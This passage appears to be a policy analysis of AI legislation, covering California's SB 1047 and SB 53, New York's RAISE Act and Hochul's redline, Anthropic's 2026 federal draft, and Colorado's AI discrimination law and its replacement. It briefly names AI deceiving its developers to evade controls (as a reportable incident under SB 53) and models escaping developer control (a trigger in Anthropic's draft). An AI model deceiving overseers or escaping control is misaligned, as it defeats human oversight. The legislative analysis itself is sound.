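The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show what changed late in the session, though they do not record who asked for each change. Legislators dropped a proposed regulatory division and kept only a board. They replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance. The bill had banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause critical harm, and legislators changed "can" to "will." One change made the bill stricter by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

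Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. Wiener replied that companies building a powerful technology would now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers," according to Legal Dive.

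Amodei believes SB 1047 never had a chance of becoming law in its original form. He has an interest in defending his company's more cautious approach, but Newsom's veto of even the softened version supports his view.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that his administration had enlisted experts to help develop an alternative, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on their report. In April 2025, Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Propose Competing Remedies for AI Safety* (2025) described a clash between legislators who wanted light-touch rules and those who wanted stricter ones. Most of the attention was on SB 53, which Wiener had already made much narrower than SB 1047.

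The legislature cut the bill further at the end of the session. It left an Assembly committee on August 29 with an amendment that weakened it, and by September 5 legislators had made dozens more deletions and additions, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Less than two weeks later, Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall many of the details. The public therefore does not know which of these groups asked for which cuts.

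Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the earlier bill's written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It drops the duty of care, the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the annual audits.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue tests a new model and finds that it can give expert help in making a biological weapon. The company adds safeguards, but they sometimes fail. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the remaining risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the company can release the model if it publishes a summary of its risk assessment and follows its own "frontier AI framework," the document describing how it manages catastrophic risks.

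The framework has some legal force. If it rules out releasing such a model and the company releases it anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which in this example is only 0.05 percent of the company's revenue. But the company wrote the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers. SB 1047 would have covered employees in general, along with some contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a danger outside her own work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

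SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which may be more capable than those they have released. It added a ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules matter because the law relies heavily on what companies disclose about themselves.

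Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain why he accepted SB 53. He had objected that a focus on large models could give people a false sense of security, but SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law did follow the recommendations of the experts he had enlisted, so he could reasonably say it had a better basis in evidence, and it also placed much lighter requirements on companies.

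### Which companies supported it

Anthropic supported SB 53. Amodei wrote that the company had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill. By his account, Wiener had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company, which Amodei did not name, would support the bill or stay neutral. If he is right, the industry had something close to an informal veto over the bill.

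Other companies, venture capital firms and lobbying groups opposed the bill, according to a news report headlined *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. In a letter to Newsom that did not name SB 53, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant with state safety rules if they met federal or European standards. Two executives at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI bills risked violating constitutional limits on how states regulate interstate commerce.

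The enacted law contains a narrower version of OpenAI's idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, and companies can then satisfy the state rule by following the federal one. The clause covers only incident reporting and doesn't mention European standards. It may have come from OpenAI or from someone else who wanted to avoid duplicate reports.

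SB 53 may have taken the place of a stronger version of the same bill, perhaps one closer to the draft that Anthropic says it supplied. It did not displace SB 1047, because Newsom had already vetoed that bill. KQED headlined its report on the signing *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Still, before SB 53 no state had a law specifically on the safety of frontier models, and companies could drop their voluntary safety policies whenever they liked.

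### The RAISE Act reaches Hochul

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores, who had worked for several technology companies, sent the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and another that December, before introducing the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* quotes him as saying that some of them engaged in a "very substantive" way. Others, particularly California venture capital groups, offered no edits and later spent money to defeat the bill.

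The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Like SB 53, it was mostly about transparency, but stricter. A company's safety plan had to describe protections that, if carried out, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm." A company could not release a model if its own tests showed that the model posed an unreasonable risk. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, even if they had no revenue. That probably included Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the researcher Ilya Sutskever that most of SB 53 would not apply to.

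The word "reasonable" was a weak point. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted it. A company deciding whether to release a model would not know which risks the state would consider unreasonable. SB 53 largely avoids that problem by letting companies set their own limits.

NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto RAISE. The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with New York lobbying firms. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services," including online petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI." The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills in the state. Its Google ads against RAISE appeared more than 6 million times, and some of its Facebook ads came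 with a form letter to the governor.

These sums are small compared with what AI companies earn, and the lobbying contracts may have covered other bills. The legislation also had support from labor groups, some investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and 84 percent of New Yorkers in one poll backed it.

Hochul held on to the bill for months. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the trade association Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had recently held fundraisers for her. Supporters of the bill also held a fundraiser, so the donations alone do not explain which side she took.

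### The December redline

New York's governor can return a passed bill with proposed edits, called a redline. The sponsors can accept, negotiate or refuse these "chapter amendments," but the governor can veto the bill if there is no deal. In the second week of December, Hochul sent back a redline that crossed out the whole bill. She and the sponsors had until December 19 to agree.

People who had seen the replacement told Axios it was "nearly verbatim" SB 53 (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*). The table compares the four texts, using Dayen's and Transformer's reporting for New York.

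| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act as passed | Hochul's redline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Allowed if the company follows its own framework | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care | Framework describing the company's approach | Detailed protocol with reasonable protections | Framework describing the company's general approach |
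| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million for any violation |

RAISE's penalties match what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. The redline cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent for a first violation and by almost 97 percent for a repeat violation, so repeat violations would no longer carry a higher maximum.

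The definition of an incident may matter more than the change in deadlines. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, but nobody has been hurt yet. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. The company might therefore not have to report the theft until it was too late for officials to prevent the harm.

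California's SB 53 requires developers to report physical harm. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* slightly understates the law by saying that it requires reports only of physical harm, whereas New York's bill covered potential risks before anyone was hurt.

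Accounts of the redline differ on incident reporting. Axios' source listed "a requirement to report security incidents" among the deletions, whereas Dayen described a 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents. Both could be right if the source meant events like the theft above, which SB 53's definition of safety incidents mostly excludes. Axios also reported that the redline removed requirements that would have applied to future models from foreign developers such as China's DeepSeek, though American developers had little obvious reason to want that cut.

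The redline was Hochul's opening offer, so its figures may differ from those in the signed law. The final agreement still borrowed from California's law and was weaker than the bill both chambers had passed, whatever the sponsors recovered in negotiations.

The evidence of displacement is stronger here than in most cases, because only the governor's decision is uncertain. Before the redline, insiders told Transformer that an outright veto was unlikely, especially now that California had a law, but they worried that Hochul would weaken the bill. If they were right about the veto, the sponsors might have gotten more by refusing her text. But they would have risked getting nothing, which is what happened to Bauer-Kahan when Newsom vetoed her chatbot bill, AB 1064, that October.

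### How a compromise becomes a ceiling

The order of events helped the industry. When New York's legislature passed RAISE in June, California had not yet enacted SB 53, so Hochul had no signed law on frontier models to copy. By December she had one, and companies that had wanted a veto could instead make the more moderate-sounding request that she adopt the same rules another Democratic governor had accepted in the state where much of the industry is based.

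Axios reported that AI companies and startups were urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely, and a Tech:NYC representative told *The New York Times* the same thing, according to Dayen. By copying California instead of vetoing the bill, Hochul could give the industry most of what it wanted and still sign an AI safety law.

SB 53 was a compromise suited to California's circumstances. Wiener had lost a stricter bill to a veto the year before and, if Amodei is right, needed another large company to stop opposing the new one. In New York, Bores and Gounardes had already passed a stricter bill through both chambers. By adopting SB 53's language, New York accepted concessions its own legislature had not needed to make.

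Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states to follow, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But states can also treat a blueprint as a minimum, as Senator Zolnikov of Montana did with Connecticut's privacy law, and the same may have happened with frontier AI. Amodei wrote that SB 53's passage allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois.

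This is the best evidence against the idea that a light law permanently limits later ones, though Amodei is describing his own company's achievements. The Illinois law counts for more than the other five bills because it passed, and passing a bill is much harder than promoting one. SB 53 seems to have limited New York's law in the three months after Newsom signed it, but it did not limit every state that followed. Political conditions also changed in 2026, so Illinois might have passed a strong law even without California's example.

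Opponents also tried to deter legislators from sponsoring such bills. In the week of the redline, Leading the Future, a pro-AI campaign group that had promised to spend $100 million in the midterm elections, began running ads against Bores's campaign for Congress. Legislators in other states who saw those ads might well have decided that copying SB 53 was safer than starting from RAISE, but no one has measured how many did.

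### The case for matching laws

New York has good reasons to want California's rules. If both states define an incident the same way, a company needs only one set of procedures and can send nearly the same report to each, which leaves its staff more time to deal with the incident. Two attorneys general with matching statutes can also share legal interpretations and build on each other's cases.

Before Hochul acted, MultiState (2025) suggested another advantage: similar laws in two large states might better withstand a federal challenge. They would also make companies' complaints about a patchwork less convincing. Critics told Dayen that once a large state had given up its stricter bill, others would instead find it harder to resist the Trump administration's efforts to limit state rules.

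The practical argument for matching California's law is weaker for deadlines and penalties than for definitions. A company with 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California can send both reports within 72 hours. A larger fine in one state costs nothing to a company that obeys the law. Conflicting definitions are a burden because lawyers have to work out separately for each state whether an event counts as a reportable incident, possibly during an emergency. Hochul could have adopted California's definitions and kept New York's shorter deadline and higher penalties.

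The argument about small businesses, which has some force in privacy law, doesn't apply very well here either. The companies covered can afford lawyers in two states, since SB 53's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and RAISE applied to those that had spent more than $100 million on training.

A second, identical law also adds less protection than a different one would. Companies generally release the same model everywhere, and New Yorkers can already read the safety frameworks that California requires companies to publish. A New York copy usefully adds another enforcer and a backup if a court strikes down California's law. But a release ban in New York would probably have protected Californians too, because few companies would want to withhold a model from New York alone.

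### Anthropic's draft for Congress

In 2026 Anthropic wrote a frontier AI bill and gave it to members of Congress. Politico obtained the confidential draft and published it on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, proposals the company had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier models, and it borrowed one of its central terms from California.

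The draft would have required independent evaluators to examine AI companies and their models. The government could have stopped a dangerous model in the following way:

1. An evaluator, which the company could pay as long as the payment did not depend on the result, finds an imminent risk and reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
2. Commerce asks a federal court to block the model and makes its own case for doing so.
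3. The court decides without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and considers how an order would harm the developer, users and the public.
4. The court can block the model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

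The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft used them to limit the government's emergency power to stop a model, so a model likely to kill 40 people would not have qualified. New York also borrowed text from California, but Anthropic's draft gave the text a new function.

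*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it on the market.

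Both federal bills would have overridden state laws specific to frontier AI, including California's and New York's laws and Illinois' SB 315, but not child-safety laws. Anthropic's draft was also meant to keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Commerce could not have set its own standards, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later.

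Although the draft was weaker than FRONTIER in some respects, Hashim acknowledged that it was better in others. It had good rules on companies' security and covered models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research. It would also have required outside evaluations, an important measure missing from California's SB 53.

### Anthropic's response

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the company had written its framework as legislation because congressional offices wanted to see it in that form. He conceded that the text on preemption needed work and promised a revision that would give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a company can shut a model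 down. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

Cimino compared the draft's provisions for blocking models to the emergency procedures for workplace and chemical hazards, and said courts should guard against abuse of such a substantial power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notice and argue about it afterward. He also doubted that ordinary hazards were a good comparison, since some mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible.

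Amodei later defended court review more generally, arguing that an agency that can block models at will may become careless about what it approves, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is plausible for routine approvals, where the agency has time to prepare a case, but less convincing in an emergency, when the government may get most of its information from an evaluator the company chose.

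Anthropic had its own reasons to worry about arbitrary government power. Mowshowitz noted that the government had acted first and argued later with one of the company's models, Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion." Cimino said the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. If both descriptions are accurate, the company and the government could have spent the first days of an emergency disputing which powers the government still had.

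In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the draft. He wrote that Anthropic should not have made it look like a complete bill, that its preemption clause was too broad, and that he had not read the text. He called it less than a first draft of what AI safety law should contain. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Both descriptions can be sincere if the company considered the ideas ready and the wording unfinished, but a congressional office could easily have treated the wording as an offer.

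Anthropic's record looks mixed when judged by the same standard as other companies' records. Its amendments to SB 1047 would have loosened a strict bill. According to Amodei, its draft for SB 53 was stronger than the final law. Its 2026 draft required less of companies than FRONTIER on evaluators and on blocking models, so it was an industry-backed alternative, much like Amazon's privacy draft in Virginia. The 2026 draft would also have overridden the Illinois law that Amodei was proud of helping to pass.

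In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European standards, while Anthropic's draft would have replaced some state rules with federal ones. Either approach would have left companies with fewer sets of rules to follow, and how well either protected the public would have depended on the standards that took over. Anthropic's draft specified its standards, so critics could find its weaknesses more easily than those of OpenAI's general request.

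Amodei wrote that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', and power to delay or block a release on safety grounds. He said federal rules should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. In October Cimino had promised revised language on preemption. By December Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislative text again, and thought an informal framework to help members of Congress write their own bills might be better.

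## Replacing a law before it takes effect: Colorado

Governor Hochul asked for a less strict version of New York's frontier AI bill before she would sign it. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, also a Democrat, instead signed a strict AI bill in May 2024 and then pressed legislators to weaken it. They postponed the law once and replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply with it.

### What the 2024 law required

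Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, wrote SB 24-205 with Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, who introduced a matching bill. They hoped other states would adopt the same framework. When Governor Lamont threatened to veto Maroney's bill, Rodriguez went ahead alone, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). His bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22.

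As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Unlike the Texas law, it could hold a company responsible for discrimination the company had not intended, because the definition included impact.

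Developers and deployers both had a duty of care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. They also had more specific duties:

- Developers had to tell their customers what data they had used, what the system's limits were and how they had tested it for discrimination. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and its known customers.
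- Deployers had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the one from the federal agency NIST. They had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system.
- Deployers had to notify people before using a system to make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review if that was technically feasible.

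Courts would presume that a company that did all this had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program and the assessments if they met certain conditions, but they still had to notify people and let them appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

Under SB 24-205, a large employer using the hiring tool that favored men in the earlier example would have had to assess the tool for such discrimination every year and record what it had done about it. A rejected applicant would not have seen the assessment, because the employer had to show it only to the attorney general, if asked. The law also exempted these assessments from public records requests. Like the Workday model, it relied on companies to examine their own tools, but it also required them to act on what they found.

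### Signed with reservations

Polis's administration had urged Rodriguez to create a task force instead of passing the bill. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI law on May 17, 2024, "with reservations." In a letter to legislators quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he worried about the law's effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements" and objected to its "complex compliance regime" and to a patchwork of state rules. He welcomed the long wait before the law was then due to take effect, in February 2026, and asked legislators to use the time to improve it. Ruthie Barko of the trade group TechNet said that companies had won some improvements but that most of their concerns remained.

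By signing the bill, Polis gave its supporters an advantage that their counterparts in California and New York lacked, because the strict law would take effect if the legislature did nothing. Companies needed a new bill, and Rodriguez, as majority leader, controlled the Senate's calendar.

However, he had agreed to make changes. In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsors signed a joint letter calling for revisions, according to *Colorado's AI Act*, an account of the dispute by Simon, a lawyer. In spring 2025 Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318. Three representatives of the Colorado Technology Association testified against it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's hearing record (2025).

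The privacy lawyer David Stauss told the IAPP that the bill failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for how customers use a system after its release (*Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*). Supporters of a simple delay then tried to pass one at the end of the session, but Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the 2024 law, stopped it with a filibuster.

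### Four bills in a special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21, 2025, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million. He also put the AI law on the agenda, citing "widespread agreement that changes need to be made." Rodriguez told Axios (*Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session*, 2025) that the subject was too messy for a short session and that opponents who asked for changes really wanted "to kill my policy."

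Legislators introduced four bills on the AI law. The Colorado Sun (2025) and The Sum & Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025) identified the main supporters of the two that advanced.

| Bill | What it would have done | Main supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 4 (Rodriguez and Titone) | Replace the law with rights to notice, an explanation and correction of data | Colorado AFL-CIO, ACLU of Colorado | Became a delay to June 30, 2026 |
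| HB 1008 (Lindstedt and Carter, Democrats) | Replace the law with short disclosures and a statement that existing laws apply to AI | Technology groups, Ibotta, Polis officials | Sponsors cut it to a delay until October 2026 |
| HB 1009 (Republican) | Limit the law to employment and public safety, and delay it to August 2027 | – | Rejected in committee |
| SB 8 (Republican) | Repeal the law and rely on existing ones | – | Rejected in committee |

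HB 1008 was an industry-backed alternative. Its sponsors introduced it with the support of the Colorado Independent AI Coalition, a group of small companies, and Ibotta, a Denver company that runs a shopping app. TechNet's Andrew Wood called it "still a big step in the right direction," according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of 'non-human' nature* (2025). Two officials from Polis's administration also praised it at the first hearing.

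The consumer group EPIC (2025) objected that HB 1008 provided "no real protections because it merely reiterates existing law." That was mostly fair, since an employer that used AI to discriminate was already breaking the law. But under a new provision in the bill, a rejected applicant would have learned the name of the system and its developer, which could have helped her find other people the same tool had rejected.

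Businesses did not all support HB 1008. In *Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session* (2025), the Colorado Chamber asked for amendments to both HB 1008 and SB 4. It was concerned about HB 1008's wording on the responsibilities of developers and deployers, the same issue that had divided companies in the spring. SB 4, Rodriguez's bill, would have shifted some of the burden from deployers to developers. According to EPIC, it came out of talks between consumer and labor groups and the state's schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses.

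SB 4 was much weaker than the 2024 law. Like HB 1008, it would have dropped the risk assessments and the appeals process. EPIC, which supported SB 4, said it pared the law down to "only the most important individual rights." Labor and consumer groups were therefore willing to give up much of the law in August 2025, before anyone had challenged it in court.

Technology companies still found the requirements that SB 4 kept too demanding. Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association said it was "technically infeasible" to list the 20 personal characteristics behind each rejection. Nina DiSalvo of the advocacy group Towards Justice answered that AI decisions could not be transparent without such explanations.

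### Why the August deal collapsed

By Saturday, SB 4 was stuck in the Senate Appropriations Committee, where Democrats had a 4-3 majority and at least one of them might have voted no. Rodriguez changed the committee's membership to give Democrats a 5-2 majority. On Sunday night, Democratic leaders told colleagues they had the framework of a deal with consumer advocates and some technology companies. By Monday morning the deal was falling apart, mainly over liability, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

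SB 4 would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could collect full damages from either. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 80 percent at fault and the software company 20 percent. The applicant could demand the whole sum from the software company, which would then have to try to recover $80,000 from the employer. This rule would protect the applicant if the employer had no money, but it would also make a large developer the obvious company to sue, even if its customer had caused most of the harm.

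Accounts differ on who broke the deal. Rodriguez told the Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." He said his coalition had reached the deal less than 24 hours earlier and that undoing it took only a few more hours (Wilson, 2025, *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor*). According to Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*, the Business Software Alliance said only that the proposed deal "fell short."

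Simon adds that SB 4 had originally protected companies from joint liability in some circumstances, and that Rodriguez removed those protections during debate on the Senate floor. Stateside's *Colorado Special Session Takeaways* also attributes the industry's reaction to a late liability amendment. Rodriguez withdrew the amendment, but by then the companies had turned against the bill. If this account is right, the companies rejected a harsher text than the one at the start of the session, so it's unfair to say they simply backed out. They might not have accepted the earlier version either, since they had objected to joint liability from the beginning.

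Rodriguez then replaced the bill's entire text with a new start date, June 30, 2026. Titone took her name off it, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road." The Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce welcomed the extra time. Polis signed the delay on August 28.

Simon cites an Axios count of more than 100 companies and organizations that hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, though the count doesn't separate the bill's opponents from its supporters. He concluded that companies' heavy lobbying that session had gained them only a short delay, and that the 2024 law had proved hard to undo. His reading was reasonable at the time, but he underestimated how much the delay would matter. It gave the legislature another regular session before companies had to comply, and in that session the legislature repealed the law.

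### A unanimous proposal and then a lawsuit

The next proposal, a replacement for the law, came in March 2026 from a work group that Polis had convened. Its members, who included business, consumer and labor representatives, backed it unanimously. A coalition led by labor groups called itself "cautiously optimistic."

On April 9, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser to block the 2024 law, claiming that it violated several parts of the U.S. Constitution (HR Dive, 2026). On April 24, the Trump administration's Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The department said that the law forced companies to discriminate by making them prevent unintended disparities between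 groups, and that it allowed discrimination by exempting AI used to expand an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

The strength of that argument depends on how a company would have complied. An employer whose tool passed too few women might find that the tool penalized gaps in employment, which had little to do with the job. The employer could remove that penalty for everyone without considering anyone's sex, or it could lower the passing score for women alone, which would be the kind of unequal treatment the Justice Department objected to. SB 24-205 required reasonable care but prescribed neither method, so a court might have upheld the duty of care while limiting how companies could meet it.

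No court decided the question. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked to suspend the deadlines in the case. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred the state from investigating or penalizing violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI had not yet filed that request, but was to do so or amend its complaint within 28 days after Colorado adopted a new law or rules under the old one.

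The June 30 start date therefore mattered much less. Because only the attorney general could enforce the law, Weiser's agreement was enough to stop all enforcement. If the law had let injured people sue, an order against state enforcement would not have stopped their cases. Weiser himself had doubts about the law, and The Colorado Sun had counted him among the law's critics the previous August.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session ended.

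### What the new law removed and kept

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to decisions made from that day on. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision in the fields the 2024 law covered, except legal services. The table compares the 2024 law with the new law's final text from the Colorado General Assembly.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
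|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination laws apply |
| Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Required, except for some small deployers | Not required, but companies must keep compliance records for three years |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, data, limits and how they tested for discrimination | Uses, data, known limits and instructions for proper use |
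| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering it | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person if possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the types and sources of data | A description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days; data types and sources on request |
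| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The legislature removed nearly everything that required a company to look for discrimination, but kept most of what a person could ask for after a decision. These rights are useful, but they don't replace the assessments. A woman the hiring tool screened out can find out that software scored her and what kinds of data it used. As in Connecticut, she won't learn the tool's pass rates for men and women, and nobody has to calculate them.

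The explanation she receives may also be less detailed. The 2024 law entitled her to the main reasons for the decision, such as a two-year gap in her work history. The new law requires a description of the decision and of the tool's role, so an employer might write only that software ranked the applications and hers was below the cutoff. The attorney general must adopt rules on these notices and could require more detail.

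The right to human review is better defined than before. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence and "not default to the system output." These requirements address the common worry that reviewers approve whatever a computer recommends.

The weakness is the phrase "commercially reasonable." If a third of the 900 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the employer would need 75 hours of a trained person's time to fill ten jobs, and would probably argue that this was not commercially reasonable. A bank that turned down a single mortgage application would find that much harder to argue.

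Patients lost more protection than job applicants did. The new law covers health care, but most of it doesn't apply to hospitals, doctors and health plans subject to the federal health privacy law, except in their employment decisions. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and some further information if a tool helps decide who gets financial assistance. The 2024 law exempted them only for certain recommendations that a health care provider had to act on before they took effect.

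The new law also settles the dispute over liability that ended the August deal. A court hearing a discrimination case must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. In the $100,000 example, the software company would generally owe $20,000. The law does not expand joint and several liability for developers and deployers.

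In return, deployers got a rule that neither developers nor deployers can use a contract to make the other cover liability for their own discrimination. A large software company therefore can't use its standard terms to pass its share of the liability on to employers that buy its product. The law also provides that using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination claim, much like Connecticut's SB 5.

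Until 2030, the new law requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation the state has found, if it can be fixed and the company didn't break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The 2024 law offered a defense only to companies that discovered and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise followed a recognized risk standard.

The state may not find many. The act gives the attorney general's office $46,190 for the fiscal year ending in June 2027, on the assumption that it will need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, so the office may get more later. Still, California has less than seven times Colorado's population, and its agencies expected to need 11 more people to enforce AB 1018.

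Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix violations. This requirement is in the same subsection as the 60-day period for fixing violations and expires with it at the start of 2030, so the law requires only two reports.

### How far industry backed the replacement

SB 26-189 fits the definition of an industry-backed alternative because it requires less of companies than the law it replaced, and business groups had spent two years asking for a lighter law. They argued that the 2024 law went too far and would hurt innovation and lead to job losses, Axios reported. At a bill signing on May 14, Polis said he was "so excited to lower the cost of doing business in Colorado" (Axios, 2026).

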